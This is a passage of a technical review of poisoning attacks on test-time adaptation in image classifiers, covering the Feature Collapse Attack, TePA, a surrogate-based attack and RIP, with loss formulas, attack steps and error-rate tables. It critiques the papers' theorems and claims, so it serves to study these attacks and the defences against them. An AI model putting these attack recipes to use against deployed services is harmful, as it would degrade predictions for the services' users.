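Here $h_i$ is the feature list of benign image $i$ before the model adapts to the batch, and $h_i'$ is the same image's feature list afterwards. The estimated mean of the image's predicted class is $c_i$, and $g$ is the average over the whole batch. The distance $d$ is cosine distance, which is 0 for two lists that point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. (The paper says "cosine similarity" at one point, but the losses only make sense with a distance.)

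The attacker maximizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ncc}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{col}} + \sum_i p_i\, d(h_i, h_i'),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class. The nearest centroid loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ncc}}$, drives features away from their class center. The feature collapse loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{col}}$, has a minus sign, so it pulls them towards the global center, where the classes are harder to tell apart. The feature scattering loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sc}}$, rewards any change in the features, and the factor $p_i$ gives more weight to images that the model is confident about.

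An example with two features and two classes shows the intended effect. The class means are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the global mean is (2, 2). The attack moves a benign image of the first class from (4, 1) to (2, 3).

| Cosine distance of the image from | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own class mean | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| The other class mean | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| The global mean | 0.14 | 0.02 |
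| Its original features | 0 | 0.26 |

All three losses favor this move, which brings the image closer to the wrong class without the attacker needing to know the right one.

The attacker again uses projected gradient descent to find malicious pixels, but reverses the sign to increase the loss. In each of 100 rounds, the attacker simulates the model's adaptation, compares the benign features before and after it, and changes each malicious pixel by 2/255. No pixel may end up more than 8/255 from its original value.

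Rifat and colleagues then tested the losses separately and in combination. These are TeBN's benign error rates on CIFAR-10-C:

| Losses used | Benign error rate |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 20.0% |
| Nearest centroid | 21.2% |
| Feature collapse | 23.2% |
| Feature scattering | 34.3% |
| Nearest centroid and feature collapse | 23.2% |
| Feature scattering and feature collapse | 35.9% |
| Feature scattering and nearest centroid | 37.9% |
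| All three | 38.9% |

Feature scattering causes most of the damage, and by itself it does as much as the Distribution Invading Attack does with true labels. The nearest centroid loss, which relies most directly on neural collapse, is the weakest when used alone, and it slightly lowered the error rate against EATA. However, it adds 3.6 points when combined with feature scattering.

A possible reason is that, as printed, the nearest centroid and feature collapse losses use features from before adaptation, so malicious pixels can affect them only indirectly, for example by shifting the averages $c_i$ and $g$. The feature scattering loss includes the adapted features. It also doesn't involve class means, which may be why the attack works on test images whose features haven't collapsed.

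### The theorem behind the losses

Rifat and colleagues base their losses on a theorem that robust risk is the sum of natural risk and boundary risk. Robust risk is the probability that a model misclassifies an input that someone may have altered slightly. Natural risk is the probability that it misclassifies the unaltered input. Boundary risk is the probability that it classifies the unaltered input correctly but some small alteration would change its prediction.

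In simplified notation, the theorem is

$$R = P(F(X) \neq Y) + P(A)\cdot P(F(X) = Y),$$

where $F(X)$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the true label and $A$ is the event that some allowed alteration changes the prediction. The appeal for an attacker is that $P(A)$ involves no labels.

The proof starts correctly. Let $u(X)$ be 1 if an alteration can change the prediction for $X$ and 0 otherwise, and let $v(X)$ be the probability that the original prediction is correct. Boundary risk is then $\mathbb{E}[u(X)\,v(X)]$. The next line replaces this with $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]\cdot\mathbb{E}[v(X)]$, but in general

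$$\mathbb{E}[uv] = \mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \mathrm{Cov}(u,v).$$

The step is valid only if $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated, and the proof does not justify that assumption. They are probably correlated, because an image near the border between two classes is both easier to flip and more likely to be misclassified already.

The theorem is false as a general equality. Suppose half of all images are easy: the model always classifies them correctly, and no small alteration changes that. The other half are hard: the model classifies half of them correctly, and a small alteration can always flip its prediction. The natural risk is 0.25 and the boundary risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the robust risk is 0.5. The theorem instead gives a boundary risk of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and a robust risk of 0.625.

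*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) had already proved a sound version, an upper bound on robust risk that keeps the product inside the expectation, and used it to train robust models with few labels. The attack itself doesn't depend on the faulty step, because it multiplies each image's confidence by that image's change in features before adding up the results, as in $\mathbb{E}[uv]$.

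The theorem also fits the attack only loosely. It assumes a fixed model and altered inputs, whereas this attack alters the model and leaves the benign inputs unchanged. Errors on unaltered inputs are natural risk by definition. Boundary risk becomes relevant only if the whole batch is treated as the "input" and only the malicious images in it are altered. The theorem therefore motivates the losses, but the case for them depends on the experiments.

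### How much damage the attack does

The main experiments use ResNet-32 on the CIFAR benchmarks at all five severity levels and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity level 3. Again, 40 of the 200 images in each batch are malicious. The table gives TeBN's benign error rates.

| Benchmark | No attack | Distribution Invading Attack, true labels | Feature Collapse Attack | Feature Collapse Attack, source weights only |
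| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.0% | 34.1% | 38.9% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.4% | 64.2% | 64.0% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 43.8% | 51.5% | 51.1% | 49.0% |

The label-free attack does more damage than the labeled one on CIFAR-10-C and almost the same amount on the other two benchmarks. The results for TENT, EATA, SAR and SoTTA are similar. SoTTA had resisted the targeted attack in *MedBN*'s tests, but here its error rate on ImageNet-C rose from 42.8% to 50.3%, about as much as TeBN's.

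An attacker without labels can do better than one with them, possibly because the labeled attack maximizes cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. That attack can keep increasing its loss on images the model already misclassifies without causing more errors. Cosine distance, which the label-free attack uses, can't exceed 2, and this limit may lead the attack to affect more images. The experiments don't test this explanation, but the result does mean that the labeled attack doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve.

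The Feature Collapse Attack also outperformed the labeled attack on CIFAR-10-C with other numbers of malicious images. With 10, it raised TeBN's error rate to 25.1%, compared with 23.3% for the labeled attack. With 80, the rates were 49.8% and 45.3%.

Rifat and colleagues suspect that the advantage disappears on the other benchmarks because neural collapse holds less well when there are more classes. Sparse batches could also explain it. In a batch of 200 images drawn evenly from 1,000 classes, about 80% are the only image of their class. Such an image is its own class center, so its nearest centroid loss is always zero. But sparse batches seem to weaken the attack only slightly. With batches of 64 images on CIFAR-100-C, the Feature Collapse Attack produced an error rate of 69.0%, compared with 70.9% for the labeled attack.

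The near-tie on ImageNet-C is not very impressive, because neither attack had much effect there. Wu and colleagues raised TeBN's error rate by 31 points with half as many malicious images, though they used true labels and set no pixel limit. The results also depend on the network. On MobileNet-v2, a smaller image classifier, the Feature Collapse Attack raised the ImageNet-C error rate from 54.2% to 71.4%, again within a fraction of a point of the labeled attack.

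Hardening the source model helped in some cases. The attack still raised the error of a Wide ResNet-28 trained with AugMix from 15.4% to 24.3% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training, which includes deliberately perturbed images in the training data, limited the increase to about 2 points (19.2% to 21.4%). But on CIFAR-100-C, the adversarially trained model's error was 42.0% without an attack, higher than the AugMix model's 36.4% under attack. The attack also kept much of its effect against median normalization, mixed statistics, entropy filters and sharpness-aware updates.

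#### With the source weights only

The attacker in the main experiments knows the model's current weights. Rifat and colleagues also tested an attacker who has only the source model, and they report that this makes the attack about 2 points less effective. For TeBN, the loss actually ranges from 2.0 points on ImageNet-C to 3.8 on CIFAR-100-C. The loss on ImageNet-C is over a quarter of the attack's total effect there.

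The two versions of the attack performed differently against TeBN, although they should do equally well because TeBN never updates its weights. Something else must have differed between the experiments, such as the statistics in the attacker's copy of the model, and the paper doesn't explain what. The test still suggests that the attack works without the current weights, but exactly how much less effective it is without them is uncertain.

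### What the attacker still sees

The Feature Collapse Attack works without labels, but the attacker must have a copy of every other image in the batch before the system processes it. In every round, the algorithm combines the malicious images with other people's real, benign images and computes the benign images' features.

Nguyen and Nguyen nevertheless list the attack as grey-box, with no access to user data. The grey-box label fits only the additional test with source weights, and the published algorithm does access user data. Their description does fit the version they adapted for their own experiments, which puts the attack's losses into a framework that uses only the attacker's images.

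Su and colleagues rule out access to the benign images as unrealistic. Such access also weakens the original objection about labels, because someone who can see the images can often label them, for instance by running them through a larger classifier that copes better with corruption. Those labels would contain some mistakes, but they don't have to come from the model under attack. A realistic attacker probably has both the images and approximate labels, or neither.

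An attacker with neither could try stand-in images, as Wu and colleagues did for their targeted attack. The Feature Collapse Attack seems well suited to this because it has no particular victim, so any public photographs with similar corruption might work. Rifat and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show how much damage the attack could do without access to other users' images.

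## Poisoning weight updates across a stream of batches

In continual TTA, weight updates persist after the batch that caused them, so an attacker who can't see other people's images can target the model's weights instead. The malicious samples don't have to share a batch with their victims, and the attacker can prepare them without knowing who the victims are.

### How a bad update persists

After each batch, TENT subtracts a small multiple of the entropy gradient from the weights. After $T$ batches, the weights are

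$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta \bar H(B_t;\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar H$ is the average entropy over the batch. Each malicious batch adds a term to this sum, and TENT never removes one. Updates from benign batches can offset the damage, but the model computes those updates from its own predictions, which the attack has already distorted.

In a toy example, a model tells cats from dogs by a single score $z$, and the probability of "cat" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Benign cats score 2, benign dogs score −2, and they arrive in equal numbers. The model adds a shift $b$ to every score, and entropy minimization can change only $b$. Each image changes $b$ by $p(1-p)z$ times the learning rate, which raises $b$ if the model classifies the image as a cat and lowers it if the model classifies the image as a dog. An attacker wants to raise $b$ until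 the model labels every dog a cat.

| Shift $b$ | Score of a cat | Score of a dog | Average push from benign images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.024 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.031 |
| 1.7 | 3.7 | −0.3 | +0.007 |
| 1.9 | 3.9 | −0.1 | +0.025 |

If $b$ is below about 1.6 when the attack stops, benign images bring it back towards 0. Above that point they increase it further, because the model's predictions for dogs are so uncertain that dog images hardly change $b$, while cat images still raise it. Benign images then raise $b$ past 2, where the model classifies dogs as cats. At 1.7 the model still classifies every image correctly, so an operator who checked only accuracy would see nothing wrong.

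In the toy example, a malicious image can push $b$ by up to 0.22, while benign images push back by at most 0.031 on average, so one malicious image in eight is enough to outweigh the benign ones. These numbers don't carry over to a real network, which has thousands of adjustable parameters, but both kinds of outcome appear in the experiments below, where some models recover and others mostly don't.

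Entropy minimization can also fail without an attacker. On a mixture of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, *STAG* (2024) reports an accuracy of 13.3% for TENT and 30.6% for the same network without adaptation. Niu and colleagues tracked the gradient while such a model failed. It suddenly grew, then fell to almost zero as the model settled on one label for every image, leaving too little gradient to undo the damage.

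### Which samples cause the largest updates

Attackers have often tried to damage TENT with samples whose predictions have high entropy. The usual reason, as Su and colleagues put it, is that such samples "would induce high updating gradient". A short calculation shows that this reason is only partly correct.

A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

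$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = p_c\,(\mathbb{1}[c=k] - p_k),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c=k]$ is 1 if $c$ and $k$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. The entropy is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_c (\log p_c + 1)\,\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + 1) + p_k\sum_c p_c(\log p_c + 1).$$

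The last sum equals $1 - H$, because the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H).$$

Since TENT moves against the gradient, a class's score rises whenever $\log p_k$ is greater than $-H$. This always holds for the leading class, unless all classes with nonzero probability are tied. *Properties of Minimizing Entropy* (2021) similarly proves that, under a different way of computing probabilities, the largest probability always grows and the smallest nonzero one always shrinks. Entropy minimization therefore reinforces the class the model already ranks highest, even if that class is wrong. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that sharpening a wrong prediction can suppress a correct class that was close behind.

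With two classes, the gradient has the following size:

| Probability of the leading class | Entropy | Size of the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

An image that leaves the model completely undecided has the highest possible entropy and causes no update. A very confident prediction causes only a small update, a problem that *Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) describes as vanishing gradients. The gradient peaks between these extremes, at a top-class probability of about 0.82 when there are two classes. With ten classes, and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine, it peaks at about 0.67, where the entropy is 59% of its maximum.

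High-entropy samples can still cause large updates if their predictions aren't exactly uniform. If a ten-class model gives 30% to one class, 0% to another and 8.75% to each of the other eight, the entropy is 90% of its maximum, but the gradient for the leading class is 0.26, more than any two-class prediction can produce.

The weight update depends not only on the gradient for the scores but also on how strongly each weight affects the scores, which depends on the image's features. Niu and colleagues measured the gradient over all the parameters being trained and found that some low-entropy samples also had large gradients, so removing high-entropy samples removed only some of the samples with large gradients.

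*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) offers another reason why high-entropy samples hurt adaptation: their gradients may be biased and unreliable. If so, the harm comes more from the direction of the update than from its size. The attacks below give some support to that view.

### TePA, an attack prepared without the target model

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack called TePA at about the same time as Wu and colleagues developed theirs. The TePA attacker knows which adaptation method the service uses and roughly what kind of data its model was trained on. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or weights and never sees its predictions, so they have less access than a black-box attacker.

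The attacker trains a surrogate model and prepares all the malicious images on it. To attack TENT, Cong and colleagues trained a VGG-11 network on 70,000 ImageNet pictures, shrunk to CIFAR size. The targets were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The attacker looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 32/255} H\big(f_s(x+\delta)\big),$$

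where $f_s$ is the surrogate and $x$ is an ordinary image. The search takes 200 rounds and randomly resizes the image in some of them, so that the perturbation doesn't rely on quirks of the surrogate. The attacker needs no labels.

Cong and colleagues attacked four methods and changed the malicious input to suit each one.

| Method | What it updates | Malicious input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTT (test-time training) | The feature extractor, by learning to predict how an image has been rotated | Images altered to spoil that prediction at all four angles |
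| DUA | A running average of the batch normalization statistics | Images with random noise added |
| TENT | $\gamma$ and $\beta$, by minimizing entropy | Images altered to raise entropy |
| RPL | $\gamma$ and $\beta$, using pseudo-labels and a loss that tolerates wrong ones | The same images as for TENT |

In the best-known result, ten malicious samples cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 adapted with DUA from 76.20% to 41.83% on clean CIFAR-100 images. The paper's introduction incorrectly attributes this result to TTT. The samples were images with random noise, which anyone could make without a surrogate model or optimization.

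Ten samples were enough because of DUA's settings. It adapts to one image at a time, and the first image gets about 10% of the weight in the running average. Later images get progressively less, down to 0.5%. Ten malicious images sent to a newly deployed model therefore make up about 55% of its statistics, compared with about 5% if they arrive after 500 benign images. The measurements are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 images with glass blur, 50 malicious samples cut a new ResNet-18's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.0%. When 500 benign images had come first, accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.1%.

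TENT took far more effort to damage. Cong and colleagues sent it up to 40 malicious batches of 200 images each, or 8,000 images, which lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.9% to 57.4% on glass blur and from 91.6% to 84.4% on clean images. TENT recomputed its statistics on the benign evaluation images before each measurement, so this damage must have come from changes to the weights.

The target model's predictions on the malicious images were probably not close to uniform. Average entropies during the attack on TENT stayed below about 1, whereas uniform predictions over ten classes would give 2.3. Maximizing the images' entropy on a different network seems to have given them mid-range entropy on the target, where gradients are large.

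#### Whether the model recovers

In the main experiments, all the malicious samples arrive before any benign traffic. Cong and colleagues then tested what happens when benign images follow. The accuracies below are for glass blur on CIFAR-10, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model that received the same benign images without an attack.

| Method | Malicious inputs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Benign inputs that follow | Accuracy then | Without an attack |
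| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 100 images | 62.9% | 26.0% | 5,000 images | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| DUA | 500 images | 58.1% | 42.0% | 500 images | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| TENT | 40 batches | 63.9% | 57.4% | 40 batches | 60.9% | 68.9% |
| RPL | 40 batches | 63.9% | 59.6% | 40 batches | 62.7% | 65.6% |

Cong and colleagues call recovery "inevitable". TTT and DUA recovered almost completely, though TTT did so slowly. After 100 malicious images, 50 benign ones raised TTT's accuracy by only 3.5 points, and after 500 benign images it was still below its starting point. Users would have received worse predictions in the meantime.

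The evidence doesn't support the claim for TENT, which had closed less than a third of the gap to the never-attacked model after as many benign batches as malicious ones. More benign batches might have closed the rest, but the experiment ended there.

The order of the batches mattered little for TENT. Its accuracy was 60.9% when the malicious batches came first and 59.7% when they came last, as expected if the damage is roughly a sum of small updates. Order mattered much more for DUA, because its running average gives less weight to older inputs. Its accuracy was 66.2% with the malicious images first and 44.4% with them last.

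Cong and colleagues also tested a mix of malicious and benign inputs. When each input in TENT's stream had a 20% chance of being malicious, accuracy was 6.6 points lower on glass blur and 11.6 points lower on low-contrast images than with benign inputs alone.

### An attack under new rules

Su and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by giving the attacker unrealistic advantages. They assume an attacker who knows only the source weights, can't see other users' inputs, and has to inject malicious samples while the system is adapting. They fault TePA for sending all malicious samples before adaptation begins. TePA's main experiments do this, but it also includes tests with mixed traffic and tests where benign traffic comes first.

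The new rules aren't stricter in every respect. Su and colleagues' attacker has the exact source weights and receives the full list of predicted probabilities for each query, neither of which TePA's attacker has. The attack uses them as follows:

1. Start with a surrogate that is identical to the source model.
2. Take a batch of images with known labels and perturb them in 40 rounds of projected gradient descent on the surrogate.
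3. Submit the perturbed images and record the probabilities that the service returns.
4. Train the surrogate for ten steps to reproduce those probabilities, then prepare the next batch.

In step 4, the attacker minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\hat\theta_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\theta_t)\big)\Big],$$

averaged over the malicious images. Here $h(x;\theta_t)$ and $h(x;\hat\theta_t)$ are the probabilities from the deployed model and the surrogate, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The service sees each malicious image only once, because all 40 rounds of the search run on the attacker's own computer. If the service returned only labels, this version of the attack would lack the information it needs for step 4.

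#### Keeping the features ordinary

Perturbed images often have internal features unlike those of any benign image. A model that learns something false from them may then not apply it to benign images. Su and colleagues add a constraint to prevent this. Before each normalization layer $l$, they summarize an image's features by their mean and covariance over all positions in the image. They then compare the original image with its perturbed version:

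$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathcal{N}(\mu^l,\Sigma^l)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu^l,\tilde\Sigma^l)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution, $L$ is the number of layers, and the tildes mark the perturbed image. The attacker minimizes the attack loss plus a weighted penalty for each layer, and raises the weights during the search for as long as the features differ.

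Su and colleagues justify the constraint by arguing that if malicious and benign features have the same distribution, a loss that the attacker achieves on one set should generalize to the other. But if the features matched completely, the predictions would too, so the malicious images would be classified as well as the originals and the attack would fail. The constraint matches only means and covariances, which leaves the attacker some freedom. The argument also concerns a fixed model, whereas the attack works by changing the model. As with the theorem behind the Feature Collapse Attack, the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

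#### Two kinds of wrong prediction

The high-entropy objective, Notch High Entropy, pushes the prediction for each malicious image towards zero probability for the true class and equal probabilities for all the others. With ten classes, the target for a picture of a cat is 0 for "cat" and 1/9 for each other class.

At that exact target, the entropy gradient is zero again, because $\log(1/9) = -H$ for the nine tied classes. In practice, the deployed model will assign one of them a slightly higher probability. Entropy minimization then reinforces that class, which is certain to be wrong. Plain entropy maximization does not guarantee an error, because the class with the slightly higher probability may be the right one.

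With the same surrogate and feature constraint, plain entropy maximization raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C to 38.8%, while the notch version raised it to 73.9% even though it aims for slightly less entropy. This is good evidence that pointing the update in a wrong direction matters more than making predictions as uncertain as possible.

The other objective, Balanced Low Entropy, produces confident mistakes, which can pass through a filter that rejects uncertain inputs. An attacker who simply maximizes the error tends to push every image towards the same class, and EATA and ROID give less weight to such one-sided data. Su and colleagues instead pair each true class with a different wrong class, so that all classes remain represented among the predictions. They choose pairs that the surrogate already tends to confuse, which they track in a running record.

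### What the attack achieved

Su and colleagues tested continual adaptation at corruption severity 5. The table gives benign error rates on CIFAR-10-C. It uses versions of TePA and the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) that follow the new rules. The TTAC method matches the features of test images to those of the training data.

| Method | No attack | DIA | TePA | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
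| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.6% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| Average | 18.3% | 20.1% | 21.7% | 36.3% | 35.6% |

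Without any adaptation, the model misclassifies 43.8% of these images. The high-entropy attack pushes the error rates of TENT and RPL far above that, so their users would be better off with the original model. The attack hardly changes the error rates of CoTTA and ROID.

The two new attacks produce almost the same average error, but they work best against different methods. The high-entropy attack does nearly all its damage to TENT and RPL. For the other five methods, it raises the average error only from 17.4% to 21.5%, while the low-entropy attack raises it to 28.6%. An attacker who knows which method the service uses can pick the more effective attack.

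On ImageNet-C, the high-entropy attack raised TENT's error from 63.5% to 78.0% and SAR's from 61.3% to 72.6%. CoTTA's error rose by less than one percentage point, to 63.8%, and ROID's rose from 53.4% to 57.7%. All four error rates stayed below the unadapted model's 82.1%. The test did not include EATA, RPL or TTAC.

The CIFAR-100-C results are harder to interpret because TENT did badly there even without an attack. Its error was 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted model. The high-entropy attack raised TENT's error to 92.1%. But an older attack, which pushes each image towards the next class in the list, lowered it from 60.3% to 33.9%, apparently by interrupting a failure that was already under way.

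#### Which parts of the attack matter

An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, gave the following error rates on CIFAR-10-C:

| Model used to craft the images | Feature constraint | TENT, high-entropy attack | EATA, low-entropy attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | No | 63.0% | 18.8% |
| Source model | Yes | 37.3% | 23.3% |
| Surrogate | No | 72.8% | 20.2% |
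| Surrogate | Yes | 73.9% | 45.2% |
| Current weights | No | 72.0% | 25.5% |
| Current weights | Yes | 73.6% | 52.3% |

The high-entropy attack on TENT can raise the error to 63.0% even when the attacker has only the source model and uses neither surrogate training nor the feature constraint. Adding the constraint to this simple version makes it much weaker. The low-entropy attack on EATA depends on both surrogate training and the constraint, and without the constraint it barely works even when the attacker has the current weights.

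In the bottom rows, knowing the current weights gives the attacker no advantage against TENT and an advantage of about 7 points against EATA. So although the white-box assumption may be unrealistic, dropping it makes little difference in this experiment, provided that the service returns probabilities.

### The dispute over exaggerated risk

Su and colleagues conclude from these results that TTA methods are "more robust than previously believed". Rifat and colleagues, in a paper for the same conference, conclude that existing defenses are almost ineffective. A detail in Su and colleagues' appendix explains much of the disagreement.

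Their main text and algorithm describe test batches that mix malicious and benign samples, but the appendix describes whole malicious batches placed between benign ones. In that arrangement, malicious samples never share a batch with benign images, so they can't affect the batch statistics that normalize those images. The experiments therefore measure only the damage that carries over from earlier batches. Rifat and colleagues tested a different attack, putting 40 malicious images into the victims' own batch of 200, so both results can be correct.

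The Distribution Invading Attack's weak result is unsurprising, because the test removed the shared statistics on which it mainly relies. In their version, Su and colleagues also crafted the images on the unchanged source model and filled half of each attacking batch with clean images. The attack's average error of 20.1% shows that it does little lasting harm to the weights.

In other ways, the test was generous to the attacker. By default, half of all the samples were malicious, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that the attacker must not monopolize the service. An appendix gives error rates for smaller shares, here with the more damaging of the two attacks for each method:

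| Method | No attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 50% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TENT | 20–21% | 39.2% | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 19% | 19.9% | 21.3% | 26.8% |

An attacker who controls even 10% of the traffic nearly doubles TENT's error but achieves almost nothing against SAR, so a general statement about the robustness of TTA doesn't fit both methods.

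Su and colleagues also set a generous limit on pixel changes, letting each color value move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 steps out of 255. Cong and colleagues allow 32 steps, and Rifat and colleagues allow 8. Su and colleagues say that heavy corruption makes the added noise less noticeable and that the images might evade human inspection. That seems plausible for pictures already full of static, but less so for ones that are foggy or too bright. They report no results with a smaller limit, so it isn't clear how much of the damage would remain. The attacker's images also come from the same corrupted test data as other users' images, whereas a real attacker would have to guess the kind of corruption.

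The low error rates of CoTTA and ROID are the best evidence for the claim of robustness. Both methods average their weights over time, and Su and colleagues credit this averaging, among other practices, for their resistance. But neither of the new attack objectives targets weight averaging, since one exploits entropy minimization and the other gets past confidence filters and diversity weights. The attacker also only tries to make the surrogate misclassify the malicious images themselves, without simulating how the model will adapt. An adaptive attack on CoTTA could simulate its slow updates and look for images whose effect survives the averaging.

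CoTTA appears less secure than the CIFAR-10-C table suggests. On ImageNet-C, a standard attack damaged it more than either of the new ones. This attack maximizes each malicious image's classification error on the source model, with no surrogate training and no feature constraint. Spread evenly over the stream, it raised CoTTA's error from 63.0% to 68.8%. When Su and colleagues concentrated the malicious batches in a short period, the error rose from 62.5% to 72.4%.

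## Collapsing a model with unmodified images

All the attacks described so far alter the malicious images. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attack called Reusing of Incorrect Predictions (RIP), which leaves every image unmodified and needs only the labels that the service returns. It works because a model that trains on its own predictions also trains on its mistakes.

Suppose a model mistakes some noisy pictures of airplanes for birds. The attacker picks airplanes as the victim class and proceeds as follows:

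1. Submit labeled pictures of airplanes and note which ones come back with a wrong label.
2. Add those pictures to a pool of earlier mistakes.
3. Submit pictures from the pool in the next batch. The model adapts with "bird" as the pseudo-label and becomes more confident in the error.
4. Check the new predictions and repeat.

The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs. Hoang and colleagues call RIP the first black-box attack on continual TTA and class TePA as white-box. The white-box label seems unfair, because TePA's attacker never sees the target model's weights or even its predictions. RIP's contribution is to use unmodified images, so a detector that looks for altered pixels would find nothing. An ordinary user could even set off the same process accidentally by repeatedly submitting the same difficult images.

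### What counts as a collapsed model

The goal of RIP is model collapse, for which Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, had given a formal definition. Let $Y_t$ be the true label of an input at step $t$ and $\hat Y_t$ the predicted one. A model has collapsed from step $\tau$ if, for some non-empty set of classes $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}}$,

$$\Pr\{Y_t \in \tilde{\mathcal{Y}}\} > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \lim_{t\to\tau}\Pr\{\hat Y_t \in \tilde{\mathcal{Y}}\} = 0.$$

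In other words, these classes still occur in the data, but the model has stopped predicting them. (Steps are whole numbers, so the limit really means that the probability is close to zero by step $\tau$.)

This definition covers very different amounts of damage, from a model that gives every image the same label to one that classifies 99 classes perfectly but never predicts the hundredth. Hoang and colleagues add that a collapsed model can't recover unless the operator restores the source weights. Their claim doesn't follow from the definition, but it fits the earlier finding that the entropy gradient almost vanishes once a model has settled on one label.

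Models also collapse without an attacker. *RDumb* reports that on long, slowly changing streams, all but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that never adapts.

### The two-Gaussian model

Hoang and colleagues explain RIP with a toy classifier. Each input is a single number. Inputs of the left class follow a bell curve with mean −1, and those of the right class follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier keeps an estimated mean and variance for each class and assigns each input to the class whose curve is higher at that point. The boundary between the classes starts at 0.5. After each batch, the estimated mean of class $y$ becomes

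$$\hat\mu_{y,t} = \alpha\,\hat\mu_{y,t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid \hat Y_t = y],$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the old value that the classifier keeps. The average runs over inputs that the classifier assigned to $y$, whether or not they belong there.

For an ordinary stream, the 2023 paper contains a theorem about how far such errors can carry the left center. Let $d_t$ be its expected distance from the true right mean, $p_0$ the share of inputs that belong to the left class, and $\epsilon_t$ the share of inputs assigned to the left class that really belong to the right. With $\alpha$ as above (the 2023 paper uses the symbol for the share replaced),

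$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le (1-\alpha)\,p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right).$$

The left center drifts towards the class on the right as long as the bracketed term is negative. With a constant $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the drift stops when the distance has shrunk from 3 to 2.7. The center drifts further only if errors become more common, which can happen if the drift itself causes new errors.

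A RIP attacker doesn't have to wait for that. Every input in an attacking batch belongs to the class on the right, but the model had assigned it to the one on the left. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed mix of classes, but a simple calculation shows the effect of selecting inputs this way. Suppose the attacker has unlimited data, both variances stay fixed, and the left center moves all the way to the average of the submitted inputs in each round.

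| Round | Boundary | Share of the right class misclassified | Average of the misclassified inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.7% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 23% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 25% | 0.74 |
| Limit | 1.39 | 27% | 0.78 |

The misclassified inputs pull the left center to the right, which moves the boundary to the right and causes more of the victim class to be misclassified. But the steps get smaller, and the boundary settles at 1.39. Selection alone quadruples the error on the victim class without making the class disappear.

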